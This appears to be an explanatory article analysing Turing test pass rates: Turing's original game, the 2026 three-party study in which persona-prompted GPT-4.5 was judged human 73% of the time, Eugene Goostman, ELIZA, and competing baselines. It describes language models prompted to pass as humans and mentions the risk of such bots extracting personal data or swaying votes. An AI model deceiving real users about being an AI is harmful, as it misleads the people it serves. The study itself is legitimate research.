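# Interpreting Pass Rates in Tests of Whether an AI Seems Human

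## The imitation game and what it means to pass

The Turing test is a text conversation in which a person, called the interrogator, asks questions to try to tell a machine from a human. Whoever answers, human or machine, is called a witness. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 and called it the imitation game. Researchers and companies have since announced many times that a program has passed it.

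Such an announcement is usually based on one number, the pass rate or win rate, which is the share of games in which interrogators judged the machine to be the human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an account of a study published in 2026, reports a rate of 73% for the language model GPT-4.5. The meaning of such a figure depends on which game people played, and Turing described several.

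### Turing's game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a parlour game that involves no machine. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and has to work out which is which. C asks questions, for instance about the length of X's hair, and the answers are typed so that C can't judge by voice. A tries to mislead C, while B tries to help, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Saying that she is the real woman doesn't help her, since the man can write the same thing.

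A machine then takes A's place, and the question is whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as when the players were a man and a woman. Turing proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. He thought it absurd to settle the older question by looking at how people ordinarily use the words "machine" and "think", because that would amount to an opinion poll. The game, by contrast, has an outcome that somebody can count. It also excludes looks, voice and physical skill, so the interrogator has to judge by the conversation alone.

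Commentators disagree about whom the machine is supposed to imitate. Some read the paper as putting the machine in the man's role, so that it should pretend to be a woman. Jack Copeland, introducing the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), thinks this unlikely because Turing gives the part of B to a man later in the paper, and in 1952 he spoke of a machine pretending to be a man. On Copeland's reading, the man-woman game provides the baseline, so the machine does well if it fools interrogators about as often as a man posing as a woman does. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings of players in the paper (man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man) and takes the variety as a sign that Turing intended a thought experiment rather than a procedure.

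The choice of pairing matters to anyone who wants to run the test. If both witnesses have to pose as women, the contest is balanced, since both must deceive. But *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) points out that the interrogator then does not know a machine may be present, and so may question the witnesses less rigorously. Modern tests mostly use the simpler version, in which the machine poses as a human and the interrogator knows that one witness is, or may be, a machine.

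### The prediction

In the paper's most quoted sentence, Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. The interrogator would therefore be wrong at least 30% of the time, and many people have since treated 30% as the pass mark.

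Turing set no pass mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates the test from the forecast. A tester can change the percentage and the five minutes, and the test could be a good one even if Turing was badly wrong about the year 2000. Gonçalves goes further and doubts that the 30% was ever a serious statistic. In the same passage, Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted", and Gonçalves reads the percentage as a round number meant to illustrate that cultural change.

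Two years later, Turing gave a much longer forecast. Diane Proudfoot reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that on BBC radio in 1952 he expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The two forecasts need not conflict, because fooling an average person three times in ten after five minutes is far easier than withstanding unlimited questioning, and a machine could do the first decades before the second.

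The paper leaves out details that an experimenter would need. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes, Turing did not say how long the game should last. He did not require a fixed length either, so interrogators might continue until they felt sure. He also did not specify the number of games or interrogators, though he wanted the interrogators to be average people and, as he added in 1952, not experts on machines. The radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952) replaced the single interrogator with a jury whose members would each judge "quite a number of times". A machine would pass if it fooled a "considerable proportion" of the jury, but Turing did not specify the number of times or the proportion.

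Later writers have proposed their own rules for passing. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three. A machine passes if interrogators identify it correctly no more than 70% of the time after five minutes, if it is judged to be the human more often than chance, or if interrogators make errors as often as they do in the man-woman game. Because a machine can pass by one rule and fail by another on the same conversations, the choice of rule behind a reported pass deserves as much attention as the result.

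### One witness or two

In a three-party test, such as Turing's 1950 game, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine and must pick the human. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to a single witness and says whether it is human or machine. Turing remarked in the 1950 paper that examiners often play the game this way, "with the player B omitted", in oral examinations to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it by rote. The 1952 jury also faced one hidden witness at a time, sometimes a machine and sometimes a man.

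In both forms, the pass rate is the number of games in which interrogators judged the machine human, divided by the number of games the machine played. Its meaning differs between the two, as some invented figures show.

Suppose a machine plays ten three-party games, and in six of them the interrogator picks it as the human. Its pass rate is 60%. The interrogators were right in the other four games, so their accuracy is 40%. The human witnesses' combined pass rate is also 40%, because the interrogator picks exactly one witness as the human in each game. If the interrogators guessed at random, the machine's pass rate would average 50%. Turing's forecast of at most 70% accuracy corresponds to a pass rate of at least 30% in this form of the test.

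Now suppose the same machine plays ten two-party games and interrogators call it human in six. The pass rate is again 60%, but no human took part in those games, so the tester has to run separate games with human witnesses for comparison. If interrogators call eight out of ten humans human, the machine has done worse than the humans; if they call only five out of ten human, it has done better. An interrogator who answers "human" every time gives any machine a pass rate of 100%, and one who answers "machine" every time gives it zero. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing worried that jurors afraid of looking foolish would say "machine" every time without proper thought. The three-party form prevents this, since the interrogator has to name one of the two witnesses as human.

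A weakness of the imitation game is that the interrogator only has to say which witness seems *more* human, so a dull or careless human witness makes the machine's task easier.

### ELIZA, language models and prompts

Two kinds of program often appear in these tests. ELIZA, a chatbot that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, follows hand-written rules. It looks for certain words in what the user types and replies with a stock phrase or with the user's own statement turned into a question. Large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables them to write a fitting reply on almost any subject.

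The tests include ELIZA because it is weak. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024) observes that a machine may do well either because it imitates people expertly or because the interrogators are credulous. People have long tended to credit ELIZA with understanding it lacks, which is known as the ELIZA effect, and including ELIZA as a witness measures how strong that tendency is. ELIZA also serves as a manipulation check, a deliberately weak opponent that attentive interrogators should catch. If they catch ELIZA but miss GPT-4, then GPT-4 is doing something that a handful of rules cannot.

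A prompt is the text a language model receives before it replies, including any instructions from the people running the test. A persona prompt tells the model what sort of person to play and how to write. The one in the 2024 study told the models to play a young person who kept answers very short, didn't take the game very seriously, used slang and made occasional spelling mistakes.

Gonçalves holds that a machine specially prepared for the game is not a valid player, and concludes that nobody has yet seen a practical Turing test. He cites a lecture from about 1951 in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that it developed into a form intended in advance. But Turing's other remarks make such a strict rule hard to accept. In a 1952 radio broadcast, quoted by Proudfoot, he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like",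 and his 1950 paper describes a machine "programmed for playing the game" that gets sums wrong on purpose. A persona prompt looks like a permitted trick, though some of the credit for the machine's success may belong to the person who wrote the prompt.

### Human-likeness, capability and persuasiveness

Reports of a pass tend to blur the distinction between seeming human and answering correctly. In one of the specimen questions in Turing's paper, the interrogator asks the witness to add 34957 to 70764. The witness waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Whether or not Turing intended the error, it is the sort a person would make, and any computer of 1950 could have added the numbers correctly.

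Capability is what a system can reliably do across a range of tasks and conditions. Human-likeness is how well its behaviour fits what people expect of a human. A machine that answers every sum instantly and correctly is capable, at least in arithmetic, but it isn't human-like, and Turing wrote that its "deadly accuracy" would unmask it to an interrogator. He proposed having it make mistakes. This would make it seem more human, but it would also show less of what it can do.

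Persuasiveness is the power to change what people believe or do. A Turing test involves only a narrow form of it, the power to make people believe that a machine is human. A machine can be humanlike and still lack this power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie. It might converse exactly as a thoughtful person does, but it would fail the test if asked whether it was a machine.

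ELIZA shows that a program can persuade interrogators it is human without being very capable. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, interrogators judged ELIZA to be human more often than GPT-3.5 and several versions of GPT-4 with different prompts. Yet GPT-3.5 was clearly more capable than ELIZA, since it could write essays and working computer code and ELIZA could not. It is less clear whether ELIZA was human-like. Interrogators may answer "human" because a witness behaves like a person, or because it doesn't behave like the AI systems they know. Odd replies can also count against a witness. In the 2024 study, one interrogator identified ELIZA as an AI, with 67% confidence, because it gave odd responses and made no effort to convince.

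The inference from failing the game to not thinking is weaker still, because a machine may fail only because it stands out. Turing treated success as a sufficient sign of thinking but not a necessary one. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he pointed out that a man pretending to be a machine would also do badly, because his arithmetic would be slow and wrong.

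People infer from a pass that a machine is capable and that it is persuasive. The case for capability is that interrogators may ask about sonnets, sums or chess, so a machine that passes should be able to do a great deal, provided that they do ask such things and that five minutes is long enough to find the gaps. Whether any conversation could show intelligence is an older dispute. The case for persuasiveness is that a machine that can convince people it is human may also be able to convince them to part with money or change their vote. Ben Bergen, one of the researchers behind the 73% result, describes this danger to UC San Diego, saying that many people would like to use bots to extract social security numbers, win votes or sell products. But a pass does not necessarily show even that interrogators were convinced the machine was human, because an interrogator forced to choose between two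 witnesses can pick the machine with little confidence, and people need more conviction than that to transfer money or change their vote.

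## How a 73% pass rate was produced

The 73% figure comes from 254 three-party games of at most five minutes each. The interrogator chose GPT-4.5 over the human witness in 185 of them. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports this count and the results for five other machine witnesses. Comparing the six shows how much the researchers had to add to the model before it could win.

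### Players and rules

The researchers first ran the experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who had a mean age of about 21 and earned course credit. After analysing those games, they repeated it with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays its members to take part in research. This second group had a mean age of 39. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses for both groups, putting them on record in advance, so they couldn't choose a definition of passing to suit the results.

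Each participant played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness. The human witness was therefore another student or Prolific worker, who might have been an interrogator a few minutes earlier. Interrogators knew that one witness was human and the other a machine. They saw the two conversations side by side in a window resembling a messaging app, and they sent the first message in each. Players could send only one message at a time, of up to 300 characters. Neither witness could see the other's messages.

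When the five minutes ran out, or sooner if they felt ready, interrogators picked one witness as the human, marked their confidence on a slider and typed a reason. They got no feedback between rounds, so a person who had just picked a machine didn't find out and had no chance to learn from the mistake. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of 4.2 minutes and eight messages. If the two sides took turns, a typical witness had to write only about four replies. (In its text the paper puts the students' games at 445, but its table of results lists 447, and the total of 1,023 fits the table.)

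The machine witnesses fell into four groups, and each interrogator met one witness from each group. The first group was GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, and the second was Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same prompt. The third held the same two models without the persona, and the fourth held ELIZA and GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, also without the persona. Because the two persona witnesses didn't share their groups, each played about twice as many games as any other witness. No interrogator met GPT-4.5 with the persona more than once, so a few gullible people playing repeatedly can't have produced the 73%.

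Inattention is a more serious worry. Interrogators who aren't trying will pick the machine as the human half the time, so a machine judged only by them would score 50%, the same as a perfect imitation. The study included ELIZA as a manipulation check to rule this out.

### What the researchers added to the model

Jones and Bergen point out that a language model with no instructions would fail for the trivial reason that it would admit to being an AI. They therefore gave every language model one of two kinds of prompt.

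The no-persona prompt told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator that it was human. It also gave the model information that a human player would already have, including the instructions that the human witnesses had received, a description of the interface, and some news from after its training ended. Without that news, a question about recent events could have exposed it. For the student games, the prompt listed the psychology courses then on offer. For the Prolific games, it stated what participants were earning.

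The persona prompt contained all this and instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses slang and keeps replies very short. A shy teenager has a reason to answer in a few words, which gives the interrogator little to examine. Ignorance of some school subject is also easier to forgive in a 19-year-old than in somebody who writes in the style of an encyclopedia.

The researchers also added a delay before each machine reply, roughly imitating the time a person would need to read and type. The delay grew with the length of the message being answered and the length of the reply. A model can write a paragraph in a second or two, and that speed would give it away whatever the paragraph said.

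Before the main experiment, the researchers tried five prompts and seven language models in an exploratory study. They kept GPT-4.5, LLaMa-3.1-405B and this persona prompt because these did best. Picking the best of many candidates can inflate a result, because the top score is usually due partly to luck. The researchers avoided this problem by running over a thousand new games with the chosen witnesses and reporting only those. But the 73% still describes the best combination they had found, and a randomly chosen model and prompt would probably have done worse.

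### The results

The table shows how many games each machine won out of the number it played.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 74 of 107 (69%) | 111 of 147 (76%) | 185 of 254 (73%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 49 of 108 (45%) | 90 of 139 (65%) | 139 of 247 (56%) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 14 of 53 (26%) | 33 of 70 (47%) | 47 of 123 (38%) |
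| GPT-4.5, no persona | 18 of 65 (28%) | 32 of 76 (42%) | 50 of 141 (35%) |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 (18%) | 20 of 73 (27%) | 31 of 133 (23%) |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 9 of 54 (17%) | 18 of 71 (25%) | 27 of 125 (22%) |

The last column is calculated from the combined counts for the two groups. In two rows it differs by one percentage point from the paper's overall rates, which are 36% for GPT-4.5 without the persona and 21% for GPT-4o.

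Interrogators picked the human over ELIZA in about three games out of four, so most were paying attention. Some were surely guessing, but guessing pulls every rate towards 50%, so it can't lift a machine to 73%. It could raise a rate that would otherwise be well below 50%, and LLaMa's 45% among the students is the result most likely to have been inflated this way.

Jones and Bergen count a machine as having passed if its rate is not significantly below 50%, the rate that guessing would give. GPT-4.5 with the persona met a stricter standard in both groups. Its rate was significantly above 50%, which means that interrogators judged it to be the human more often than they chose the real person. LLaMa with the persona met the stricter standard only among the Prolific workers. Among the students, its rate of 45% was not significantly different from 50%, though a five-point gap is hard to detect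 in 108 games.

Under the lenient standard, both models without the persona passed among the Prolific workers, with 42% and 47%, but clearly failed among the students. The paper concludes that these models did not robustly pass. But under the paper's rule, a newspaper that had seen only the Prolific games could have correctly reported that two language models passed the Turing test without a persona.

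All six machines did worse against the students. The researchers suggest that students share more common ground and could ask about the latest slang or where to eat on campus. If so, this outweighed an advantage the persona should have had, since an introverted 19-year-old fits in better among undergraduates than among people who are 39 on average. The students still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in more than two thirds of the games.

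GPT-4o played these games without the persona, so its 21% pass rate is best compared with the 36% that GPT-4.5 scored without the persona, not the 73% it scored with it. UC San Diego lists GPT-4o among the baseline systems that "performed far worse" than GPT-4.5 and LLaMa, which makes it look as if one generation of models had raised the pass rate from 21% to 73%. In an earlier two-party test that Jones and Bergen cite, interrogators judged GPT-4o with a persona to be human 77% of the time. Two-party rates aren't directly comparable with three-party ones, but this result is reason enough not to treat 21% as the best that GPT-4o could do.

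### Fifteen minutes instead of five

The machines might have passed only because five minutes was too short to expose them, so the researchers ran a third preregistered study with a fifteen-minute limit, in which interrogators could no longer finish early. It included 205 Prolific participants and 396 games. The median conversation had 22 messages, nearly three times as many as before.

OpenAI had since retired GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 took its place, with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA won 16 of 95 (17%). Neither language model's win rate was significantly below 50%, so both passed again. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant after the researchers corrected for testing several hypotheses.

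This is good evidence that the passes didn't depend on the five-minute limit, but weaker evidence about the 73% itself, because GPT-4.5 never played the longer game. The study can't show whether the drop from 73% to 59% was due to the extra time or the different model.

LLaMa is the only language model that was tested in both the five-minute and fifteen-minute versions, and its overall pass rate was 56% in each. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the five-minute one includes students as well as Prolific workers, while the fifteen-minute study used only Prolific workers. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's rate fell from 65% in five minutes to 56% in fifteen. A drop of that size could be due to chance (a simple comparison of the counts, calculated from the paper's tables, gives a p-value of about 0.11). In the five-minute games, interrogators did better against LLaMa the longer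 they talked, but in the fifteen-minute study, those who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. Extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but not enough for them to do better than random guessing.

### Did the model pass, or the author of the prompt?

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona prompt and 36% without it. The people who wrote the prompt knew what behaviour strikes other people as human and told the model, so perhaps they deserve the credit.

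The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* gives a sceptical reading of the result, in which GPT-4.5 passed only by pretending to be less capable than it is. Segerie, who assesses manipulation risks for the EU AI Office, is quoted in the article calling the result "a bit ironic", since an AI that can produce pages of well-organised text in seconds has to hide that ability in order to seem human. Segerie concludes that the bar for seeming human was probably lower than most people had expected.

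Jones and Bergen deny that the prompt undermines the pass. They argue first that every AI system needs programming or instruction of some kind. ELIZA also follows rules that a person wrote, and nobody would refuse to call it a contestant for that reason. The comparison is partly fair, but it understates what the language model does. ELIZA's programmer wrote the wording of most of its replies in advance, whereas the person who writes a persona prompt writes none of the model's replies. When an interrogator asks the introverted 19-year-old about her weekend, or types nonsense, the model has to produce a reply on the spot that suits the character and agrees with what it has already said.

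Their second argument is that developers could in principle fine-tune a model until it acted like the persona without a prompt, by training it further on examples of that behaviour. They say this wouldn't lead to substantively different conclusions. They are right that it would be strange to fail a model for following instructions in a prompt but pass it for having absorbed them in training. But someone would still have to choose the examples, so fine-tuning would move the human contribution to an earlier stage and make it harder to see, without settling who worked out the manner that passes the test.

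A related complaint is that the persona is just a set of superficial tricks, such as slang and a chatty style that people don't associate with AI. "Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test" accepts part of this, because interrogators often gave style as their reason. It replies that a machine in a three-party test has to seem more human than about half of the real people it meets, and that superficial tricks alone can't achieve this. But if many interrogators decide mainly by style, a machine with the right style can beat a real person who happens to write stiffly.

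The results suggest that both the model and the prompt contributed to the 73% pass rate. With the same persona prompt, GPT-4.5 reached 73% and LLaMa only 56%, so the prompt alone can't explain the result. But GPT-4.5 did better than LLaMa only with the persona, and scored slightly lower without it. Calculations from the counts show that the persona raised GPT-4.5's pass rate by about 37 percentage points and LLaMa's by about 18. The 73% is therefore a result for GPT-4.5 combined with the persona prompt, and a headline that names only the model omits the prompt's contribution.

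Jones and Bergen also make a concession that matters more than their replies. The no-persona prompt told the models what game they were playing and what counted as winning, and they still did badly. Jones and Bergen say this suggests that even very capable models can't easily infer which behaviour will seem human unless somebody spells it out. Bergen told UC San Diego that the models can appear human-like but may be less able to work out what that would take. The 73% is evidence that they can appear human-like, while the 36% suggests that the ability to work out how was weak, at least in these models.

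The concession has two limits. First, a model had to guess the right manner at its first attempt, without knowing how earlier attempts had gone, whereas the researchers who wrote the prompt had several rounds of results to learn from. Few people would think of the introverted teenager persona at the first attempt either. Second, the fifteen-minute study dropped the no-persona prompt, so GPT-5 played only with the persona. GPT-5's 59% therefore doesn't show whether a newer model can find the winning manner by itself.

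Jones told UC San Diego that it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans. The group's earlier results suggest that finding a good prompt is harder. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* reports a two-party test open to the public, in which GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, while real humans did so in 66%. Some other prompts left GPT-4 below ELIZA's 22%, so changing the prompt alone could move its pass rate by more than 27 points. The 2026 paper leaves open how far its results depend on one particular prompt and recommends a more rigorous study of which features of a prompt matter. Jones's remark is easier to accept if it is about using a good prompt rather than finding one. The researchers needed several studies to find theirs, but they published its full text, so anyone can now copy it.

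### Three-party tests that older models failed

Before this study, language models had done poorly in three-party tests. Jones and Bergen cite two from 2025, one by Temtsin and colleagues and one by Restrepo Echavarría, and report that interrogators detected the machine more than 90% of the time. That implies a pass rate below 10%, less than half of ELIZA's in 2026.

Temtsin and colleagues tried to follow Turing's instructions closely. They tested GPT-4-Turbo, set no time limit, and had men imitate women to provide the benchmark Turing described. All but one of their participants correctly identified the machine. Restrepo Echavarría's test was much smaller. Interrogators identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten games, so "above 90%" slightly overstates this result. When asked how they had known, they said in effect that the machine had answered more intelligently than the human.

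That answer largely explains why the later result was so different. A model that shows everything it knows will stand out next to an ordinary person, and the persona in the 2026 study made the model hold back what it knew. Restrepo Echavarría concluded that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test, and held that nobody had yet reported a minimally serious run of it. *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test* (Giunti, 2025) disputes both claims, objecting that they rest on rigid criteria and limited experimental data.

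The older tests differ from the new ones in model and prompt, and Temtsin and colleagues' test also differs in length, so no single comparison can show which difference mattered most. The closest link between the old and new tests is GPT-4o, a GPT-4 family model that had only the minimal prompt but played on the same split screen as GPT-4.5. Interrogators found the human in 79% of its games overall, and in 83% of its games with students. These rates are closer to the older detection rates than to GPT-4.5's, which suggests that the missing persona accounts for much of the gap between the old failures and the new passes, and better models for a smaller part.

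The choice of prompt casts more doubt on a failure than on a pass. One successful prompt shows that a model can pass under the conditions of the test, but a model that fails with one prompt might pass with another. An experimenter would have had to search for prompts about as thoroughly as Jones and Bergen did before concluding that GPT-4 could not pass. The time limit may cast doubt on a pass, because the persona has faced at most fifteen minutes of questions, whereas Temtsin and colleagues let interrogators go on for as long as they wanted. The 2026 paper proposes tests of an hour or several hours, which might be more exacting.

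## Which baseline a pass rate is compared with

GPT-4's pass rate of 49.7% in the 2023 public test is above the 30% in Turing's forecast and does not differ significantly from 50%. It is more than twice ELIZA's 22% but well below the 66% that real people reached. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* calls the result ambiguous because it depends on which of these numbers the machine has to match. A fifth possible baseline, from Turing's original game, is the rate at which a man passes as a woman.

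### Turing's 30% and Eugene Goostman

In June 2014, the University of Reading announced that a computer program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and imperfect English could excuse odd answers. According to the university's announcement, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations, and Goostman convinced 33% of the judges.

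Scott Aaronson's *My Conversation with "Eugene Goostman"* objected that the 30% figure was only a forecast. Using it as a pass mark also exaggerates small differences. A blog about the event, *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, gives the program's earlier scores as 25% of judges in 2008 and 29.17% in 2012. By the 30% rule, Goostman failed in 2012 and passed in 2014 with a score about four points higher.

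The organisers describe the contest in Warwick and Shah (2015), *Can machines think?*. Each of thirty judges talked for five minutes with Goostman and a human, side by side. The judges knew that one of the two was a machine, but they didn't have to choose between them. They marked each witness separately as human, machine or unsure. The 33% counts the ten judges who did not mark Goostman as a machine, and at least four of those ten were unsure. So at most six of the thirty judges (20%) called Goostman human, well below the supposed pass mark, and the announcement was wrong to say that it had convinced 33% of them. Even Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* repeats the claim that the program convinced ten judges it was a real person.

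A third score would also count the three judges who recognised the machine but misjudged the human. Turing wrote of the interrogator's chance of making "the right identification", and one could argue that these judges didn't make it. Including them would raise Goostman's score to 13 of 30, or 43%. Warwick and Shah prefer 33% as the stricter figure, though counting only the judges who said "human" would be stricter still. Turing's wording doesn't determine which score to use, because his interrogator had to say which witness was which and could not answer "unsure".

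Critics also pointed out that other programs had beaten 30% years before. In 1991 a program called PC Therapist fooled five of ten judges at the first contest for the Loebner Prize, an annual competition for humanlike chatbots. In 2011 a version of the chatbot Cleverbot won 59.3% of 1,334 votes at the Techniche festival. Kevin Warwick, who organised the 2014 event, had already said in the University of Reading's announcement that a true Turing test doesn't fix the topics in advance. That rules out PC Therapist, because the judges in 1991 had to keep to one topic for each contestant (Warwick and Shah, 2016, *The importance of a human viewpoint on computer natural language capabilities*). The Cleverbot result is weaker because the votes came from an audience as well as from the judges.

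Cleverbot also took part in the 2014 event, where only 7% of judges failed to identify it as a machine. The 2011 test used a modified version and different voters, so the two results don't contradict each other. But they differ by more than 50 points, and someone who knew only one would badly misjudge the program.

### 50%, the rate of guessing

*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* calls the 30% benchmark arbitrary and considers 50% better justified, because a 50% pass rate means that interrogators do no better than chance. This is clearly right for a three-party test, where a machine that nobody can tell from a human will win half its games.

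In a two-party test, a perfect imitation would be judged human as often as real people are. In the 2023 test, real people were judged human 66% of the time, so a score of 50% would mean that interrogators detected the machine fairly often. A baseline of 50% is right only if interrogators happen to call real people human half the time.

Random guessing also produces 50% in both formats, and *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* gives the example of a witness that says nothing. If a tester finds no difference between a machine's pass rate and chance, critics can reply that the test wasn't thorough enough to detect one.

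The controlled two-party test of 2024 shows how easy the 50% baseline can be to meet. GPT-4 passed as human in 54% of its 100 games, which the researchers counted as a pass because it wasn't significantly different from 50%. GPT-3.5, an older model playing with the same prompt, scored 50%, so it also passed by that rule, though the paper's title and claim are about GPT-4. Human witnesses scored 67%, significantly more than GPT-4.

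PC Therapist, which fooled five of ten judges, also meets the 50% standard, as does Cleverbot's share of the votes. The organisers of the Loebner Prize later offered a silver medal to any program that fooled half the judges in a three-party game. They never awarded it, according to *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025).

### The rate at which real people seem human

The largest test so far shows why a tester needs to know how often real people pass. In "Human or Not?", an online game from the company AI21 Labs, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. Messages were limited to 100 characters, and a typical chat had only four or five from each side. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that players guessed correctly 68% of the time and likens this to Turing's forecast of at most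 70%.

Players were right 73% of the time when their partner was human and 60% of the time when it was a bot. The overall 68% therefore depends on the share of partners that were bots (about 38%, judging from the three rates) as well as on how well players judged. The bots' pass rate was 40%, which is above 30%, below 50%, and far below the 73% rate at which players recognised human partners.

Some players amused themselves by pretending to be bots, which could have lowered the 73% and made the bots look better by comparison, but most of this pretence failed. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in the humans' messages, and Jannai and colleagues found that partners correctly identified 75.3% of the players who used them, slightly more than the average. Players were more successful when they copied replies that bots had given them in earlier games. Temtsin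 and colleagues point out that Turing's two-party format gives a witness no reason to pretend to be a bot.

Other two-party tests have produced similar human rates, from 66% to 71%. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* explains that people score so far below 100% because the rate depends on what interrogators believe machines can do. When chatbots are poor, any sensible reply identifies a person. As chatbots improve, interrogators grow suspicious of sensible replies and reject more people. A machine could therefore draw level with the human rate without improving, because interrogators had begun to doubt everyone.

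The human rate for Goostman's test can be worked out from Warwick and Shah's account of the individual verdicts. In Goostman's thirty games, judges called the human witness human at least 23 times (77%) and called Goostman human at most six times (20%). Goostman passed the Turing test in 2014, but it falls far short of passing when compared with the human rate.

Some consider the human pass rate an unfair baseline, because a machine has to deceive the interrogator while a person only has to be honest. This is a good objection if the test is a contest of skill. It is weaker if the test is meant to show whether people can tell a bot from a person online, because a bot has the same disadvantage there.

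At least one machine has met the standard. GPT-4 had passed as human 54% of the time, against 67% for human witnesses. The researchers then repeated the test with undergraduates and gave the same prompt to GPT-4o, which passed in 77% of its games, against 71% for the human witnesses. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* describes this rate as slightly higher, and a six-point lead over 63 games supports no stronger claim. The abstract of the final version, published in 2025, claims the first robust pass of a two-party test only "on some interpretations", a qualification missing from the 2024 version.

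Temtsin and colleagues observe that the character in the prompt was like Goostman in some ways. The character was young, cheeky, bad at maths and not very knowledgeable, so interrogators may have forgiven GPT-4o some of the same failings.

### The rate at which a man passes as a woman

Very few people who have run a Turing test have measured how often a man passes as a woman. Temtsin and colleagues did, at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, where they ran 37 man-woman games and 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo. Each interrogator played only once.

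Interrogators identified the man and the woman correctly in 16 games (43%), so the men passed as women in 57%. GPT-4-Turbo fooled only one interrogator (3%), so it failed by every baseline. The prompt probably didn't help, since it asked for formal language, while other researchers' more successful prompts asked for slang.

GPT-4's 49.7% falls short of the stricter 57% standard and GPT-4.5's 73% exceeds it, but these comparisons are rough because the games differed in length, format and players. The interrogators' 43% was also not significantly different from chance. Temtsin and colleagues conclude that their statistics alone don't justify choosing one baseline over another, but they recommend the man-woman game because it is closest to what Turing described. That game takes more effort to run, since it always needs three people and lasted about 24 minutes on average, compared with 14 for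 the games with the machine.

The man-woman baseline addresses the complaint about fairness, because the man has to deceive just as the machine does. But the baseline depends on how differently men and women write, and on how well each sex knows the other's habits. If interrogators could detect no difference, men would pass as women half the time, and Turing's baseline would be the same as guessing. The New Zealand result is compatible with that.

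A newer game also has a human impostor, but the interrogator doesn't have to guess anyone's sex. In the Personal Imitation Game, described in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), the interrogator knows a particular person and has to tell that person from an impersonator. The researchers built a program to imitate one of themselves, using ten years of that person's messages. The interrogators, who were friends and colleagues, chose the program over another friend doing the same imitation in 7 of 10 rounds. They chose it over the real person in 7 of 20, a pass rate of 35%. The researchers stress that neither result differs significantly from chance with so few rounds. If larger studies confirmed both results, the program would pass by Turing's standard, which requires only that a machine deceive as well as a human impostor, but fail by the 50% standard.

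### The rate of a weak program

ELIZA's pass rate is useful as a lower reference point, though nobody proposes that a machine should pass for beating it. The rate has been steady, at 22% in both two-party tests and 23% in the three-party test of 2026. Some impressive systems have not clearly beaten it. Without a persona, for example, GPT-4.5 did not score significantly above ELIZA among either the undergraduates or the Prolific workers.

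ELIZA's 22% reflects more than gullibility. Some interrogators in the 2023 test thought ELIZA was "too bad" to be a current AI model, and one in the 2026 test doubted that an AI would be so rude. Part of ELIZA's score may therefore be due to the quality of modern chatbots, and the score could rise in future without any change to the program's sixty-year-old rules.

The Royal Society contest did not include ELIZA, but Goostman's four rivals scored between 7% and 27% by the organisers' count, so Goostman stood out among chatbots of its time. "Human or Not?" had no deliberately weak opponent either, and *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* raises the possibility that the players were just inattentive. Inattention is a serious concern when a test finds no difference between machines and people, but less so here, because inattentive players could hardly have called humans human 73% of the time and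 bots human only 40% of the time.

### Telling apart ability and habit

A two-party pass rate depends on both how well interrogators can tell machines from people and how readily they say "human". Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements such as whether a faint sound was present, separates the two.

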